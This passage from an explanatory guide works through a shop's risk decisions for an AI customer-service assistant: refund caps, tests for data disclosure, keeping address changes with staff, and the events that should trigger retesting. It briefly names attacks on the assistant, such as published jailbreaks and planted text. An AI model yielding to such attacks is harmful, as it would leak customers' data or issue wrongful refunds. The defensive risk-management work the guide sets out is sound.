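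The shop therefore lowers the daily cap from $3,000 to $2,400, which brings the total to $4,900, and accepts the remaining risk. In the weeks after Christmas, legitimate claims may well exceed the new cap, and some honest customers will then have to wait for an employee.

Testing can't show that the assistant will never disclose customers' details. Even if 3,000 trials produced no disclosures, 5,000 attempts could still plausibly produce up to five. So the shop lets the assistant open only the orders of the logged-in customer or of the address an email came from. Because attackers can forge a sender's address, the assistant replies only to the address stored with the order. A software bug could still expose data, so the shop has to test the access rules.

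The managers would also like the assistant to change delivery addresses after an order has left the warehouse. A thief could use this to redirect an $800 coffee machine. The clean test can't rule out a 1% success rate, which would mean 50 successes and a $40,000 loss. The shop avoids this risk by leaving address changes to its staff. Insurance could transfer part of the financial loss, but it wouldn't undo a disclosure of private data.

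NIST also recommends considering workable alternatives without AI. Employees approve some false claims too. If they used to lose the shop $4,000 a year this way, the assistant's $4,900 is only $900 more, which may be worth accepting for faster service. If they lost only $500, the directors might prefer to let the assistant draft refunds for an employee to approve.

If the program that checks refunds stops working, the assistant should issue no refunds, and the shop can test this by switching the program off. The written decision should name the executive who accepts the remaining risk, since NIST makes an organisation's leadership responsible for such decisions. It should also list what the shop couldn't measure, such as the true number of attackers.

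More specific guidance is still in preparation. NIST published the draft by Megas and colleagues in December 2025, received more than 1,400 comments, and was still developing the profile in May 2026 (NIST, 2026). For choosing and tracking responses to risks in an organisation's own AI systems, the draft says only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* will adapt its catalogue of security controls to systems including language-model assistants and agents, but NIST was still developing them in October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) NIST is also revising the 2023 framework. OWASP notes that the international standard ISO 27002, a widely used catalogue of security controls, has no control for rate limiting, and that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems,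 covers monitoring only in general terms.

### When to reopen the decision

The shop's decision applies only to the system it tested. Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes to an AI system can introduce unforeseeable risks, and that testing the changed system may be the only way to discover them. The shop should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the hidden instructions, the filter or the refund rules. Where possible, it should also use a dated version of the provider's model, so that the model doesn't change without the shop knowing.

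Other events can invalidate the assumptions behind the decision:

- The shop gives the assistant a new tool or a new kind of input. If customers can upload photos of damaged goods, for instance, the attacks on image classifiers become relevant.
- Someone publishes a jailbreak or planted text that works on the same model.
- New accounts become cheaper or easier to open, or their number rises suddenly.
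- Staff confirm three wrongful refunds in one month. At the expected rate of five a year, this would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of months, so the true rate is probably higher.
- An attack nearly succeeds, for example when an employee stops a large refund at the last moment.
- NIST publishes new guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its main guide to handling security incidents to cover AI.

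Some of these events call for a new test while the assistant keeps running. After a confirmed disclosure of customer data, or a published attack that works every time, the shop should switch off the affected function before retesting. The practices of October 2026 recommend that an organisation complete a structured risk assessment before deploying an agent or resuming its use, and that leadership be satisfied with the result before the agent runs again.
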